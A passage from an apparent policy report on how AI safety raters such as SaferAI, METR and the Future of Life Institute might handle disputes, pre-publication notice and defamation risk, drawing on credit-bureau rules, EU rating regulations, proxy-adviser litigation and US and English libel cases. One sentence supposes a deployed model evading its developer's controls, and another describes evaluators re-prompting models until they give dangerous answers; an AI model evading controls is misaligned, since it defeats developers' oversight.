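As a model for voluntary rules, the procedure works best for factual errors. If a company says that SaferAI's scorers missed a sentence in its safety framework, anyone can check the framework, and thirty days is plenty of time to do so. A rater that covers a dozen companies can also check disputes free of charge, although a company could use an AI model to draft objections to all 65 of its SaferAI scores. Credit bureaus already face a similar problem. Goodwin notes that their software rejects batches of complaints with shared wording, and that people now write complaints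 with ChatGPT. The Act lets bureaus dismiss weak disputes quickly if they give reasons and say what is missing, and this approach would suit AI raters too.

Safety judgements are much harder to fit into this procedure because they often have no furnisher. A credit bureau can check a disputed debt with a business that keeps its own record of it. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, it drew that conclusion from many pieces of evidence, and nobody else held a record that could confirm it. METR could re-examine the evidence or ask another expert to, but that would produce a second opinion, which is weaker than verification.

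In other cases, such as the Future of Life Institute's company survey, the furnisher is the rated company itself. Credit bureaus delete an unverifiable entry if the debt collector that supplied it doesn't answer a dispute, which gives collectors a reason to keep good records. The same rule would give an AI company a reason to withhold evidence, because it could then dispute a finding and wait for the rater to delete it. A rater could sensibly delete an allegation that a company skipped a particular test if the rater no longer had any document or witness to support it. But it shouldn't delete a judgement just because the company won't help to check it. Publishing the company's disagreement beside the judgement, as with a statement of dispute, would be fairer to readers.

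A rater would also have to decide which objections count as factual. The CFPB's *Consumer reporting companies have an obligation to correct errors* describes companies that claimed they didn't have to investigate disputes they called "legal". It also describes a woman who told Experian three times that her file contained a misspelled maiden name, an address that wasn't hers and the wrong Social Security number. Each time, Experian told her to contact the sources, without naming them, and it later argued in court that its duty to investigate didn't cover identifying details. The trial court disagreed, but didn't hold Experian liable because it thought the law had been unclear.

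An AI rater could similarly avoid awkward objections by calling them matters of judgement. To guard against that, it should check any factual point in an objection, even if it then leaves the score unchanged.

The Act also has a rule for damaging information from personal interviews, for example with a neighbour or friend. The bureau must take reasonable steps to confirm it with a second source who has independent and direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. A rater that hears from an employee about a broken safety pledge could adopt this rule with little change. It would be harder to adopt the rule that lets people learn which furnisher the bureau contacted, because the employee might lose their job if named. If the rater withholds the name, the company may find the allegation harder to answer.

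A credit bureau knows who bought each report and can send them a correction. A rater that publishes on the open web can correct the page and announce the change, but it has no list of the investors and insurers who relied on the old score.

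## Rules that let a rated company see and answer a rating

The procedure Daniel Ortiz used begins after a credit bureau has put a wrong entry on file. Regulators' rules for rated companies mostly apply earlier, before a rating is published, when a mistake is easier to fix because nobody has relied on it yet.

### Notice rules for credit and ESG ratings

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) requires a credit rating agency to give a company at least one full working day to look for factual errors before publishing a rating of it. The original text required only 12 hours' notice, which could run overnight. Amendments in 2013 changed this to a full working day and required the agency to contact the company during the company's working hours. They also let investors and borrowers sue agencies over some breaches.

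The EU later wrote a similar rule for ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) began to apply on July 2, 2026. Providers already in the market had until November 2 to submit a full application or stop operating in the EU, according to OneStop ESG (2026).

IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, last revised its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* in 2015. The code is voluntary, but IOSCO asks any agency whose own code differs to explain why.

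| | EU credit ratings | EU ESG ratings | IOSCO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | The rated entity | The rated company, or the issuer of a rated product | The rated entity, or the borrower or arranger behind a rated debt |
| When | At least one full working day before each rating or outlook | At least two full working days before the first rating only | Before publication, where feasible and appropriate |
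| What they can see | The principal grounds for the rating | On request and free of charge, the data behind the rating | The critical information and main considerations |
| What they may challenge | Factual errors | Factual errors before publication; also method and outcome in a later complaint | Factual errors, omissions and misperceptions that would materially affect the rating |
| Must the rater change the rating? | No stated duty, but it must disclose whether it made changes after giving notice | No stated duty | No, but it should properly evaluate the answer |

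None of these rules entitles a company to a different rating or requires the rater to publish the company's answer. A European credit rating agency can hear an objection, reject it and publish the rating, whereas a US credit bureau must delete an entry it can't verify. But ignoring a proven mistake would probably breach other duties, such as the ESG regulation's requirement that providers make sure their information is of sufficient quality.

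The ESG regulation's introduction calls the data check "a pure fact-checking tool" and adds that rated companies must have no influence on the outcome. This presumably means that a company may correct the data but may not argue about the score before it appears. A ban on all influence would make the check pointless, because correcting a wrong figure may well change a score.

After publication, the rated company can make the broader complaint that the provider misapplied its own method or that the rating doesn't represent the company. People who had no part in the rating must investigate the complaint. This is close to an appeal, although the only deadline for telling the company the result is a "reasonable period".

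Users of ratings can complain in the same way. Other stakeholders who give their name and position can raise a "reasoned concern", which larger providers must try to answer within 30 working days. An environmental group that thinks an oil company's score is too high can therefore submit its evidence. This partly addresses the worry that disputes only push scores up.

Most current ratings of AI developers would fall outside the regulation even if they counted as ESG ratings, because it exempts nonprofits, individual academics and journalists that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. But a nonprofit that charged companies to be rated, or investors for access, would have to comply.

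### The American fight over proxy advisers

The closest American counterpart covers proxy advisers, which tell pension funds and other large investors how to vote at companies' annual meetings. The two leading firms are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Suppose ISS advises shareholders to vote against a chief executive's pay because it has misread the bonus formula. The company needs to know about the mistake quickly, because a correction after the meeting won't change the vote.

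In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tried to give companies that chance. The SEC's *Proxy Voting Advice* (2021) summarises the rules, which classed voting advice as generally a "solicitation", meaning a request for shareholders' votes. The rules also added conditions to the exemptions that spare advisers the full solicitation requirements. One condition was to disclose conflicts of interest. The other two would have required ISS to let the company see its advice no later than its clients did, and to give clients a way to learn of the company's written response before the meeting. The SEC had earlier proposed giving companies several days to review the advice before clients received it, but dropped that requirement.

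SEC staff announced in 2021 that they wouldn't enforce the two conditions on access and replies, and the SEC repealed the conditions in July 2022. It was concerned that they would make the advice slower and less independent, although two years earlier it had seen little risk of either. The conditions had never been applied in practice, so the SEC had no experience of them to show which view was right.

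Business groups challenged the repeal. The Fifth Circuit held that it was unlawful and struck down part of it, while the Sixth Circuit upheld it, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts in *ISS v. SEC*. The two appeals courts considered whether the SEC had justified changing its position, so neither ruling settles whether companies ought to see the advice.

ISS had meanwhile sued over the 2020 rules themselves. A district judge ruled in 2024 that the word "solicit" could not cover voting advice from a firm with no interest in the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Manufacturers Fight for Proxy Firm Curbs as Trump SEC Sits Out* (2025) reports that the National Association of Manufacturers appealed and the SEC did not take part.

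On July 1, 2025 the appeals court ruled 3–0 for ISS, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Proxy Advisory Firm Limits Violate Law, DC Circuit Says* (2025). Paul Hastings' *Regulating Proxy Advisors* explains that the judges relied on the plain meaning of "solicit", which covers a director who asks shareholders for a particular result but not an adviser. Because the ruling concerns what Congress authorised the SEC to do, Congress could still pass a similar rule itself, if the Constitution allows one.

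Texas passed its own law, SB 2337, in 2025, which applies when a proxy adviser considers nonfinancial factors, such as environmental goals. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*, the adviser must then tell its clients and the company, and state on its website, that the advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest. The company gets notice, but the adviser has to publish this criticism of its own advice instead of the company's reply.

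ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and on August 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, a federal judge barred the Texas attorney general from enforcing it against them while the case went on. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that the judge thought their constitutional claims were likely to succeed. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025) points out that the order protects no other advisers and binds only the attorney general. The law also allows private lawsuits, which the order does not block.

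Texas appealed but dropped the appeal in November 2025. Its reason, according to Grogan-Fenn's *SB 2337 Stunted* (2025), was that the appeals court was very unlikely to rule before the trial set for February 2, 2026. The challenge was still pending on that date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas' New Proxy Advisor Law Regulates Speech, Not Securities* (2026). The Climate Litigation Database records no verdict, and the latest ruling it lists, from May 2026, denied the attorney general's request for clarification. Texas elected a new attorney general in November 2026, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*, and the state's willingness to defend the law could change.

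Other states have also lost in court. Crowell & Moring's *Proxy Advisors Glass Lewis and ISS Continue Fight* (2025) notes that a court blocked a similar Missouri law because it violated the First Amendment and conflicted with federal law on employee benefit plans. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked a Kansas law that placed extra requirements on recommendations that went against management's wishes. Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination* gives viewpoint discrimination as the ground.

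Governments have also put pressure on the two firms in other ways. *2026 Proxy Season* (Ahmadi, 2026) lists state investigations, a Florida enforcement action and a December 2025 executive order directing three federal agencies to review the industry, though no broad federal rule had followed by mid-2026. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it would not take action against ISS (Law360, *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*). In October a judge seemed reluctant to block an SEC subpoena for information about ISS's advice, despite the firm's fear of political retaliation (Law360, *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*).

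American companies therefore still have no federal right to see or answer voting advice, but the advice has changed. Ahmadi reports that ISS no longer considers board diversity when it makes recommendations on US directors, and that Glass Lewis is moving away from its standard voting policy towards customised services. Clients' preferences may explain some of this, but the pressure probably mattered too.

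### Compelled replies in the United States and Europe

American courts are suspicious of laws that make a publisher carry someone else's words. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. A 1913 Florida law gave election candidates attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, printed as prominently as the attack. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space to answer critical editorials, and the Miami Herald refused.

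The justices unanimously sided with the newspaper. They reasoned that printing a reply costs money and takes up space, so an editor might avoid criticising candidates to escape that burden. They also held that choosing what to publish is the editor's job, and that the government may not make that choice even when a reply costs nothing.

The cost argument is weak for an online rating, because the Future of Life Institute could post Mistral's answer beneath the company's F grade at almost no cost. The editorial choice argument applies in full. Justice Brennan added that the decision did not address laws that let people who prove a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. A state might therefore be able to require a correction after a court found that a rating relied on a false factual claim, even though it couldn't require raters to publish a reply from every company that disliked its grade.

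Credit bureaus must include a person's statement of dispute in later reports. A credit report goes to a few businesses and concerns a private matter, so the First Amendment protects it less strongly than a published safety grade for OpenAI, which is speech on a public question. That is probably why the law can require bureaus to include the statement.

Several European countries require publishers to carry replies from those they write about. France has had a right of reply since 1822 for anyone named in a newspaper, whether or not the article was false, and in 2004 it created a similar right for people named online. German press laws limit the right to statements of fact, but the person replying doesn't have to prove that the statement was wrong. EU law requires member states to provide a reply or an equivalent remedy when incorrect facts in a television programme damage the reputation of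 a person or company.

European and American law on the right of reply reflect different ideas of free expression. In a Spanish case in 1989, the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that a publisher could be made to print a reply, partly because the public has an interest in hearing more than one side. In *Tornillo*, the US Supreme Court gave priority to the publisher's freedom from government control. A rater based in France would probably have to post Mistral's answer if the company asked, while one in California could refuse.

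### NewsGuard's calls for comment

A rater can also voluntarily give the companies it rates a chance to reply. NewsGuard scores the reliability of news websites out of 100, using nine criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. If an analyst thinks a site fails any of them, the analyst asks the publisher for comment before NewsGuard releases the rating. NewsGuard then quotes the answer in the written explanation beside the score, or notes there that the publisher didn't reply. Publishers can also earn a higher score by changing their practices, for example by starting to publish corrections.

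Asking a publisher for comment before rating it works only if the publisher answers. In January 2019 NewsGuard was warning readers that the Daily Mail's website generally failed to maintain basic standards of accuracy. NewsGuard reported that someone at the Mail had hung up on its analyst. After the warning made headlines, the two sides talked, and NewsGuard raised the rating and acknowledged that it had been wrong on some points. Talking earlier might have prevented those errors. A sceptic could instead conclude that a large publisher got its way by complaining loudly, although NewsGuard's explanation gave readers something to check.

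NewsGuard calls a site only when the site seems to fail a criterion, so its calls are unlikely to uncover mistakes in a site's favour. An AI rater that contacted only the companies it planned to criticise would have the same problem.

### Arguments over advance notice

Giving a company advance notice of its rating is an easy way to catch factual errors. Someone at OpenAI would probably have noticed that the Future of Life Institute's scorecard and results text gave the company different grades. Correcting an error before release also means that every reader sees the right version. Even when the facts are right, it seems fair to ask for the company's account first, because saying that a developer broke a safety pledge could drive away customers or attract a regulator's attention.

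One or two days may not be long enough. One employee checking all 65 of a company's SaferAI scores over two eight-hour days would have about 15 minutes for each. That is probably enough to notice that the scorers overlooked a passage in the company's own framework, but it isn't enough to find out what a safety team did eight months earlier. A rater that alleges specific conduct should therefore allow longer.

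The delay that opponents of notice object to matters little for most AI ratings. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* came out weeks after its evidence closed, so two more days would hardly have harmed anyone. But if METR found that a model in public use was evading its developer's controls, delaying a warning by even a day could be dangerous. The IOSCO code allows for such cases by calling for notice only where it is feasible and appropriate. An agency that doesn't give notice should inform the company as soon as practical afterwards and, generally, explain why. IOSCO also warns against interpreting duties to rated companies in ways that undermine an agency's independence or its ability to issue timely ratings.

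Leaks worry financial regulators because anyone who knows that a downgrade is coming can trade on it. Under the EU's credit rating law, agency staff may discuss a possible future rating only with the rated entity or a related party. But an AI developer that receives its rating early could still brief friendly journalists, or announce a new safety policy the day before a bad grade appears. The rater can ask for confidentiality, but a company that never asked to be rated has little reason to agree.

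Showing the company the facts without the grade would make a leak less valuable. Glass Lewis has similarly let companies check the data behind a report without seeing its recommendation. But a company that hasn't seen the grade can't point out that it doesn't follow from the facts, or that two parts of the document give different grades.

Even a hurried safety policy can benefit the public, for example if notice of a rating pushes a developer to publish a framework it promised two years ago. The rater should be more careful about giving credit for such a policy, since a company may write one to improve its grade and then ignore it.

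The most serious objection to giving companies notice of a rating is that it encourages them to lobby for a softer one. A large developer can answer a request for factual corrections with 40 pages of arguments for a higher grade, and an analyst may concede a few points to publish on time. Even honest answers push scores up, because companies dispute only the errors that lower their scores. Limiting answers to facts helps, but a company can still present a plea for leniency as a fact that the scorer missed.

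Disclosure is a better safeguard. *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* requires each credit rating to indicate whether the agency showed it to the rated entity and then amended it. An AI rater could also list each change and the reason for it, so that readers could tell whether a D became a C because the rater had overlooked a document or because it read the same evidence more generously. But readers may distrust any rating that rose after the company saw it, and a rater that fears this may refuse a change it ought to make.

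Notice also gives a company time to threaten a lawsuit before the rating appears. American courts rarely block a publication in advance, but a small nonprofit might drop a true finding because it can't afford to defend itself in court. If the company's answer proves that a finding is false and the rater publishes it unchanged, the company can argue in a defamation case that the rater knew it was false. A rater that asks for comment therefore needs enough staff to read and check the answers before its deadline.

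## Lawsuits by companies that disliked their rating

American companies that sue over a poor rating usually lose, because judges treat most grades and rankings as opinions that nobody can prove false. Companies have done better when they could point to a specific false statement of fact, or to signs that the rater doubted its own findings. An AI safety rater therefore faces more legal risk from its statements about what a company did than from the grade it gives.

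### When an opinion implies a fact

The leading case began with a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974. The state athletic association put the home team on probation, but a court overturned the probation after the team's coach, Michael Milkovich, and the school superintendent testified. The next day a sports columnist wrote that anyone at the match "knows in his heart" that the two men had lied under oath. Milkovich sued, and the newspaper's owner argued that the column was opinion.

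In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990), the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead by seven votes to two. The justices refused to protect every statement that a writer might label as opinion. Someone who writes "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that support the charge, and can harm Jones as much as someone who writes "Jones is a liar".

The test is whether a statement asserts or implies a fact that a court could find to be false. Readers could take the column to mean that Milkovich had committed perjury, and a jury could check that by comparing what he told the association with what he told the court. The justices thought a writer could safely accuse a mayor of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because that accusation could not be proved false.

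The test also protects exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a newspaper reported that people at a public meeting called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". Readers understood that the speakers were complaining about hard bargaining, not alleging a crime.

It can be hard to predict whether a court will treat a statement as fact or opinion. Ohio's highest court classified the wrestling column as fact in Milkovich's case in 1984, then as opinion in the superintendent's case two years later. The Supreme Court's 1990 decision alarmed many lawyers who defend publishers, but Counts and Argentieri call that reaction unwarranted in *Demystifying the Law on Opinion and Embracing Milkovich*. The later rating cases mostly support their view.

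The justices left open whether the same rule covers defendants outside the media, which could include a nonprofit that grades AI companies. This open question probably matters little. The law professor Eugene Volokh testified to the House Financial Services Committee that First Amendment law generally protects speakers equally, without courts having to decide who counts as the media.

### What the rater knew

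A rater can publish a false and damaging statement without being liable for it. If the company suing is a public figure, it must prove actual malice, meaning that the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases.

To prove recklessness, the company has to show that the rater seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. A poor investigation isn't enough by itself, although deliberately avoiding the truth may be. Spite doesn't prove actual malice either, despite the name, because a rater can dislike a company and still believe the criticism.

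On a matter of public concern, a private figure must prove only some degree of fault, which in many states means negligence. But it must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or to win damages without proving that the statement harmed it. In suits against the media over matters of public concern, public and private figures must also prove that the statement was false.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety. They take part in the public debate and can easily get their answer into the news, two of the Supreme Court's reasons for giving public figures less protection. A start-up with 20 employees that had never sought attention might count as a private figure, so a rater should check claims about it especially carefully.

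### Credit ratings

In October 1993 the Jefferson County school district in Colorado refinanced some of its debt by selling new bonds. It had used the credit rating agency Moody's in the past, but this time it hired two competitors. The bonds sold well at first, but less than two hours into the sale Moody's published an article in which it called the outlook for the district's debt negative. Buyers cancelled orders and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost it $769,000.

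The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring other rating agencies. Moody's had rated the district's older debt and said it owed an analysis to the investors who held that debt, Education Week (1996) reported after the trial court ruled for Moody's.

The Tenth Circuit upheld that ruling in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999). The judges reasoned that creditworthiness depends on many factors, and that two analysts could weigh the same facts differently without either making a mistake. Moody's had named two causes of the district's financial pressures, a state limit on tax increases and the state's underfunding of schools, and the district didn't dispute either.

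The district argued instead that the article implied other problems, and that readers would assume Moody's had current information. The last figures it had given the agency were more than a year old. But the judges thought phrases like "negative outlook" were too general for a reasonable reader to draw a specific false claim from them. They also held that a protected opinion stays protected even if it was published out of revenge.

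The district's case against Moody's is the credit-rating case closest to most AI safety ratings, because the district had neither requested nor paid for the assessment. The judges noted that Moody's sold its opinions and promoted them as objective, and they warned that the word "opinion" shouldn't protect an agency whose analysis turned out to have materially false components.

In the second case, Orange County in California complained that its ratings were too high. The county went bankrupt in December 1994 after its treasurer's risky investments failed. It sued Standard & Poor's, arguing that accurate ratings would have stopped it from borrowing the money it lost. The county had paid for the ratings, so it sued for breach of contract and professional malpractice.

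The judge still required the county to prove actual malice, because its complaint was about the content of published speech. Standard & Poor's own lawyers reported in LibelLetter (1999) that the agency won on its 1993 ratings and that, by the county's estimate, this win reduced the potential damages by about $1 billion. But the judge found enough evidence of possible malice behind the 1994 ratings to let a jury decide.

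The county then dropped its claim for more than $2 billion in return for a refund of $140,000 of the fees it had paid. FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed* describes the county's challenge as soundly defeated. The tiny settlement supports that description, although no jury considered the 1994 ratings.

The third case shows how much a pre-publication factual check can help a rater in court. The software company Compuware had paid Moody's more than $200,000 for a rating. In 2002 it sued IBM, one of its largest customers and most important partners, and Moody's began to worry about the relationship. The agency asked Compuware for details and received one short paragraph. Its rating committee then voted to lower Compuware's rating by two levels, from investment grade to junk.

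Moody's sent Compuware the draft report and waited three days for Compuware's chief financial officer to return to the office. She asked for one factual change, the removal of "Tivoli" from IBM's name, and Moody's made it. She also called the downgrade unjustified and offered to cancel the company's unused credit line, but Moody's kept the lower rating. Compuware later sued for defamation and breach of contract. A Moody's spokeswoman said the agency had faced only one other suit of this kind, from the Colorado school district, according to Tech Monitor's *moodys dismisses compuware conflict of interest claim*.

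In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the rating agency. The judges called a credit rating a "predictive opinion" that depends on a subjective weighing of complex factors, so nobody could prove the rating false. They also found no good evidence of actual malice. Compuware complained that the report left out important facts, but it hadn't asked Moody's to include them when it reviewed the draft. The judges said this chance to review the draft greatly weakened any suggestion of malice, though they rejected the trial judge's view that Compuware had consented to publication by reviewing it.

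Compuware's contract claim failed for a similar reason. Moody's had promised to publish a rating and had done so. The judges held that Compuware couldn't avoid the actual malice rule by claiming that the agency had broken an unwritten promise to do the work competently. This was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the rule to a contract claim, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court refuses end-run around actual malice standard* (2007). One of the three judges dissented on this point, arguing that people choose their contractual duties, whereas the government imposes those in defamation law.

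The majority limited its decision to implied promises, so it does not protect a rater that breaks an express promise to a company. METR has written agreements with the developers it reviews, so if it published material that Anthropic had the right to redact, Anthropic could probably sue for breach of contract without proving that anything METR wrote was false.

### Product tests and rankings

Companies that sold physical products had more success against Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, because its reviewers had described what happened in particular tests. In 1970 the magazine reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and reported that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers. The engineer testified that this was what the phrase meant, but the judge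 didn't believe this and concluded that the engineer must have known the sentence was false. Bose won about $115,000.

An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three in 1984, 13 years after the dispute over three words began. The engineer had chosen inaccurate words for an experience that was hard to describe, but that didn't prove a deliberate falsehood. The justices also required appeals courts to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge, which gives a publisher that loses at trial a real second chance.

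The car maker Suzuki came closer to a trial on whether the testing was honest. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it rolled over too easily. According to Suzuki's evidence, the Samurai had stayed upright through repeated runs on the magazine's usual course. A staff member remarked that if they couldn't find anyone else to roll the car, he would do it. The testers then altered the course, and the car tipped.

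Suzuki sued Consumers Union in 1996 over its rollover test of the Samurai. In *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the Central District of California ruled for the publisher without a trial. A divided appeals panel revived the case because it thought a jury could conclude that Consumers Union had rigged the test and so knew its finding was false. The two sides settled in 2004 with no payment. Consumers Union stood by its testing, but said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving.

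Consumers Union had a reasonable answer to the accusation of rigging. It said it had changed the course to reproduce a dangerous manoeuvre that drivers might need to make, and a safety tester is supposed to look for failures. AI evaluators do something similar when they keep changing their prompts until a model gives a dangerous answer. A rater can defend its result more easily if it reports why it changed the test and how many unsuccessful attempts it made before one succeeded. Otherwise a company could use the unreported attempts as evidence that the rater knew its headline was misleading.

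Courts have been much more protective of raters that combined many facts into a score. ARG/US, which rates the safety of charter airlines, gave a poor rating to Aviation Charter, the operator of the plane whose crash killed US Senator Paul Wellstone in October 2002. The airline sued for defamation, but in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled for ARG/US because the rating depended on a subjective interpretation of the data, even though a court could have verified some of the data. To win, the airline would have needed to find a false statement in the underlying records.

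The research firm Gartner won two similar cases over its Magic Quadrant, a chart that sorts technology companies into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players. ZL Technologies, which sold e-mail archiving software, sued over being placed among the niche players, arguing that Gartner gave too much weight to sales and marketing and too little to product quality. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2010 because the placement was an opinion, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Mistral's objection to how the *AI Safety Index* treats open-weight release is similar.

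NetScout made a more serious allegation after Gartner named it a challenger instead of a leader in 2014, claiming that Gartner favoured companies that bought its consulting services. In 2020 Connecticut's highest court also ruled for Gartner, holding that the ranking and the criticisms in the report were opinions. The alleged conflict of interest didn't make those opinions false statements of fact, though readers might reasonably care a great deal about it.

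These results suggest that a rater with a published method and real evidence will usually win. Winning can still be expensive, though, and the NetScout case took more than five years. In some states, an anti-SLAPP law may end a weak case sooner.

### A false report to five subscribers

The most important case that a rater lost was against Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting company. In 1976 it told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to read bankruptcy filings had mistaken a filing by one of Greenmoss's former employees for the company's own. Dun & Bradstreet had not checked the report with Greenmoss, which found out about it when its president visited the bank to discuss a loan.

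Dun & Bradstreet sent the five subscribers a correction about a week later. Greenmoss wasn't satisfied with the wording and asked who had received the original report, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to say. Greenmoss sued, and a jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's immunity didn't apply because Greenmoss was a business.

In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld Greenmoss's damages award by five votes to four. Greenmoss could keep its punitive damages without proving actual malice because the report didn't concern a public issue. Dun & Bradstreet had sent the report to a few paying customers who had agreed not to pass it on, so punishing the mistake did little to inhibit public debate.

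Greenmoss's case differed from those of the companies that lost because the report was private and concerned a bankruptcy filing, which anyone can look up, rather than a judgement about creditworthiness. A federal court later drew a similar distinction between private and public ratings when it let investors sue over credit ratings that agencies had given only to a select group, as Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* explains. Carr (2018) argues in *No "Market" for Truth* that courts have become less willing to accept the agencies' free speech defence since the 2008 financial crisis, though the agencies have still defeated most suits.

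An AI rater that sold confidential reports to insurers would have some of the same weaknesses in court as Dun & Bradstreet. It could argue that the safety of a leading AI developer matters to the public in a way that one contractor's finances don't, and courts consider the subject of a report as well as its audience. But it would lose one of its best arguments by keeping the report private. Such a rater should at least record who receives each report, so that it can send any correction to everyone who saw the mistake.

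### Four statements about AI developers

Under these rulings, the four statements below run from well protected to badly exposed.

The Future of Life Institute's F for Mistral is about as legally safe as a negative statement can be, because it is a contestable judgement. But facts reported alongside a grade can be false. If the institute reported that seven reviewers had graded a company when only five had, the company could prove the error. Scores that follow strict rules are also more open to legal challenge than a panel's overall impression. For example, Stanford's transparency index scores companies on whether they have disclosed particular items, which is close to a yes-or-no fact.

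In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A court would probably treat the phrase as opinion, because there is no agreed threshold at which an AI company becomes safe. Readers can also see the statement's reasons and decide whether they justify the phrase.

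Calling a developer unsafe would carry more legal risk if the rater had inside access. If an auditor spent a month at Anthropic and then called it unsafe without explanation, readers might assume that the auditor had found something specific and alarming. METR could face this problem when a developer redacts METR's evidence. Telling readers about the redactions helps, but they still can't judge the conclusion for themselves. METR can reduce the risk by saying how confident it is and, if its agreement allows, what kind of evidence it saw.

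The statement that a company "dropped its commitment to pause" is a factual claim, because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. The Future of Life Institute's criticism of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rests on such a comparison. If the new version plainly lacks the old commitment, the statement is true and the company has no case. The risk is summarising too broadly. A company that replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one could argue that it weakened its commitment but didn't drop it. American courts forgive small inaccuracies if the substance is true, but a rater can avoid the argument by quoting both versions.

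**"Did not run the promised test."** This is the most exposed of the four to a lawsuit, because it alleges a specific failure that the company's internal records could disprove. The rater often has much weaker evidence, such as a safety report that doesn't mention the test, which shows only that the company didn't publish a result. "The company promised this test in its framework, and its safety report contains no result for it" describes what the rater knows more accurately, and any reader can check it.

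Even the narrower sentence might lead readers to conclude that the company skipped the test. A public figure that sues over such an implication generally has to show that the publisher intended it or knew about it, as the Sixth Circuit explained in Compuware's case. Adding "the company may have run the test without publishing the result" makes intent or knowledge much harder to show.

If a rater asks a company to check a factual claim before publication and the company replies with a dated log of the test, publishing the claim unchanged would be strong evidence of actual malice. The rater is in a much better legal position if the company replies only that the finding is unfair, as Compuware's finance chief did about the downgrade.

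### How disclosure helps, and its limits

A rater that shows its evidence lets readers judge its conclusion for themselves. Courts have therefore protected harsh judgements when the writer set out the facts behind them. The Tenth Circuit cites a broadcaster who called the marketing of a living will package a "scam" and a reviewer who accused an author of "sloppy journalism", both of whom had given their reasons. The Tenth Circuit contrasts these with a broadcast claim that a product "didn't work", which another court considered could be proved false because tests could show whether the product worked.

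Disclosure also makes it harder for a company to argue that a rating implies some hidden accusation, and leaves a record that the rater believed its findings and had grounds for them. But the Supreme Court warned in *Milkovich* that an opinion may still imply a falsehood if the facts given for it are incorrect or incomplete, or if the writer's assessment of them is wrong. Lower courts have been more forgiving of wrong assessments, at least where informed people could interpret the facts differently.

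This gives raters an awkward incentive to publish less detail. SaferAI published the passages and reasoning behind 780 scores, and any of them could contain a false statement that a company might sue over. A rater that published only 12 letter grades would give companies less to attack in court, and less to correct. Jefferson County lost partly because the criticism it sued over was so vague. A rater that cares about accuracy should accept the extra legal risk of publishing its reasoning and check the facts more carefully, since the actual malice rule will usually protect it from liability for an honest mistake about a prominent developer.

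### English law

A rater sued in England must usually show that a damaging factual statement is substantially true, whereas in the American cases the company had to show that it was false. English law also has no actual malice rule for public figures. If a British rater wrote that OpenAI had skipped a promised test, the rater might have to prove this without access to OpenAI's records.

The Defamation Act 2013 gives raters some protection, because a company that trades for profit can sue only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. To sue over an F, for example, Mistral would need evidence that the grade was not just embarrassing but had lost it important customers or investment, or was likely to.

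The Act also provides a defence of honest opinion. The rater must have expressed an opinion and indicated its basis, at least in general terms, and an honest person must have been able to hold that opinion on the facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the company proves that the rater didn't hold the opinion. A letter grade with published reasons should usually qualify.

For a false factual statement, the best remaining defence is often publication in the public interest. The rater must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publishing it served that interest. Judges consider what the rater did to check the statement, which often includes asking the company for its side. A British rater that skips a pre-publication factual check therefore takes a bigger legal risk than an American one.

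## Lawsuits by investors who relied on ratings

Investors who lost money on highly rated securities have sometimes overcome the opinion defence that defeats most companies that sue. They did best when the seller of the security had paid for the rating and only a limited group of buyers could act on it. Credit rating agencies still won many of these cases. Most of the American suits discussed here that were allowed to proceed were settled, so judges ruled on whether investors had a valid claim but rarely on whether the agency had done its job badly.

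### How an opinion can mislead someone

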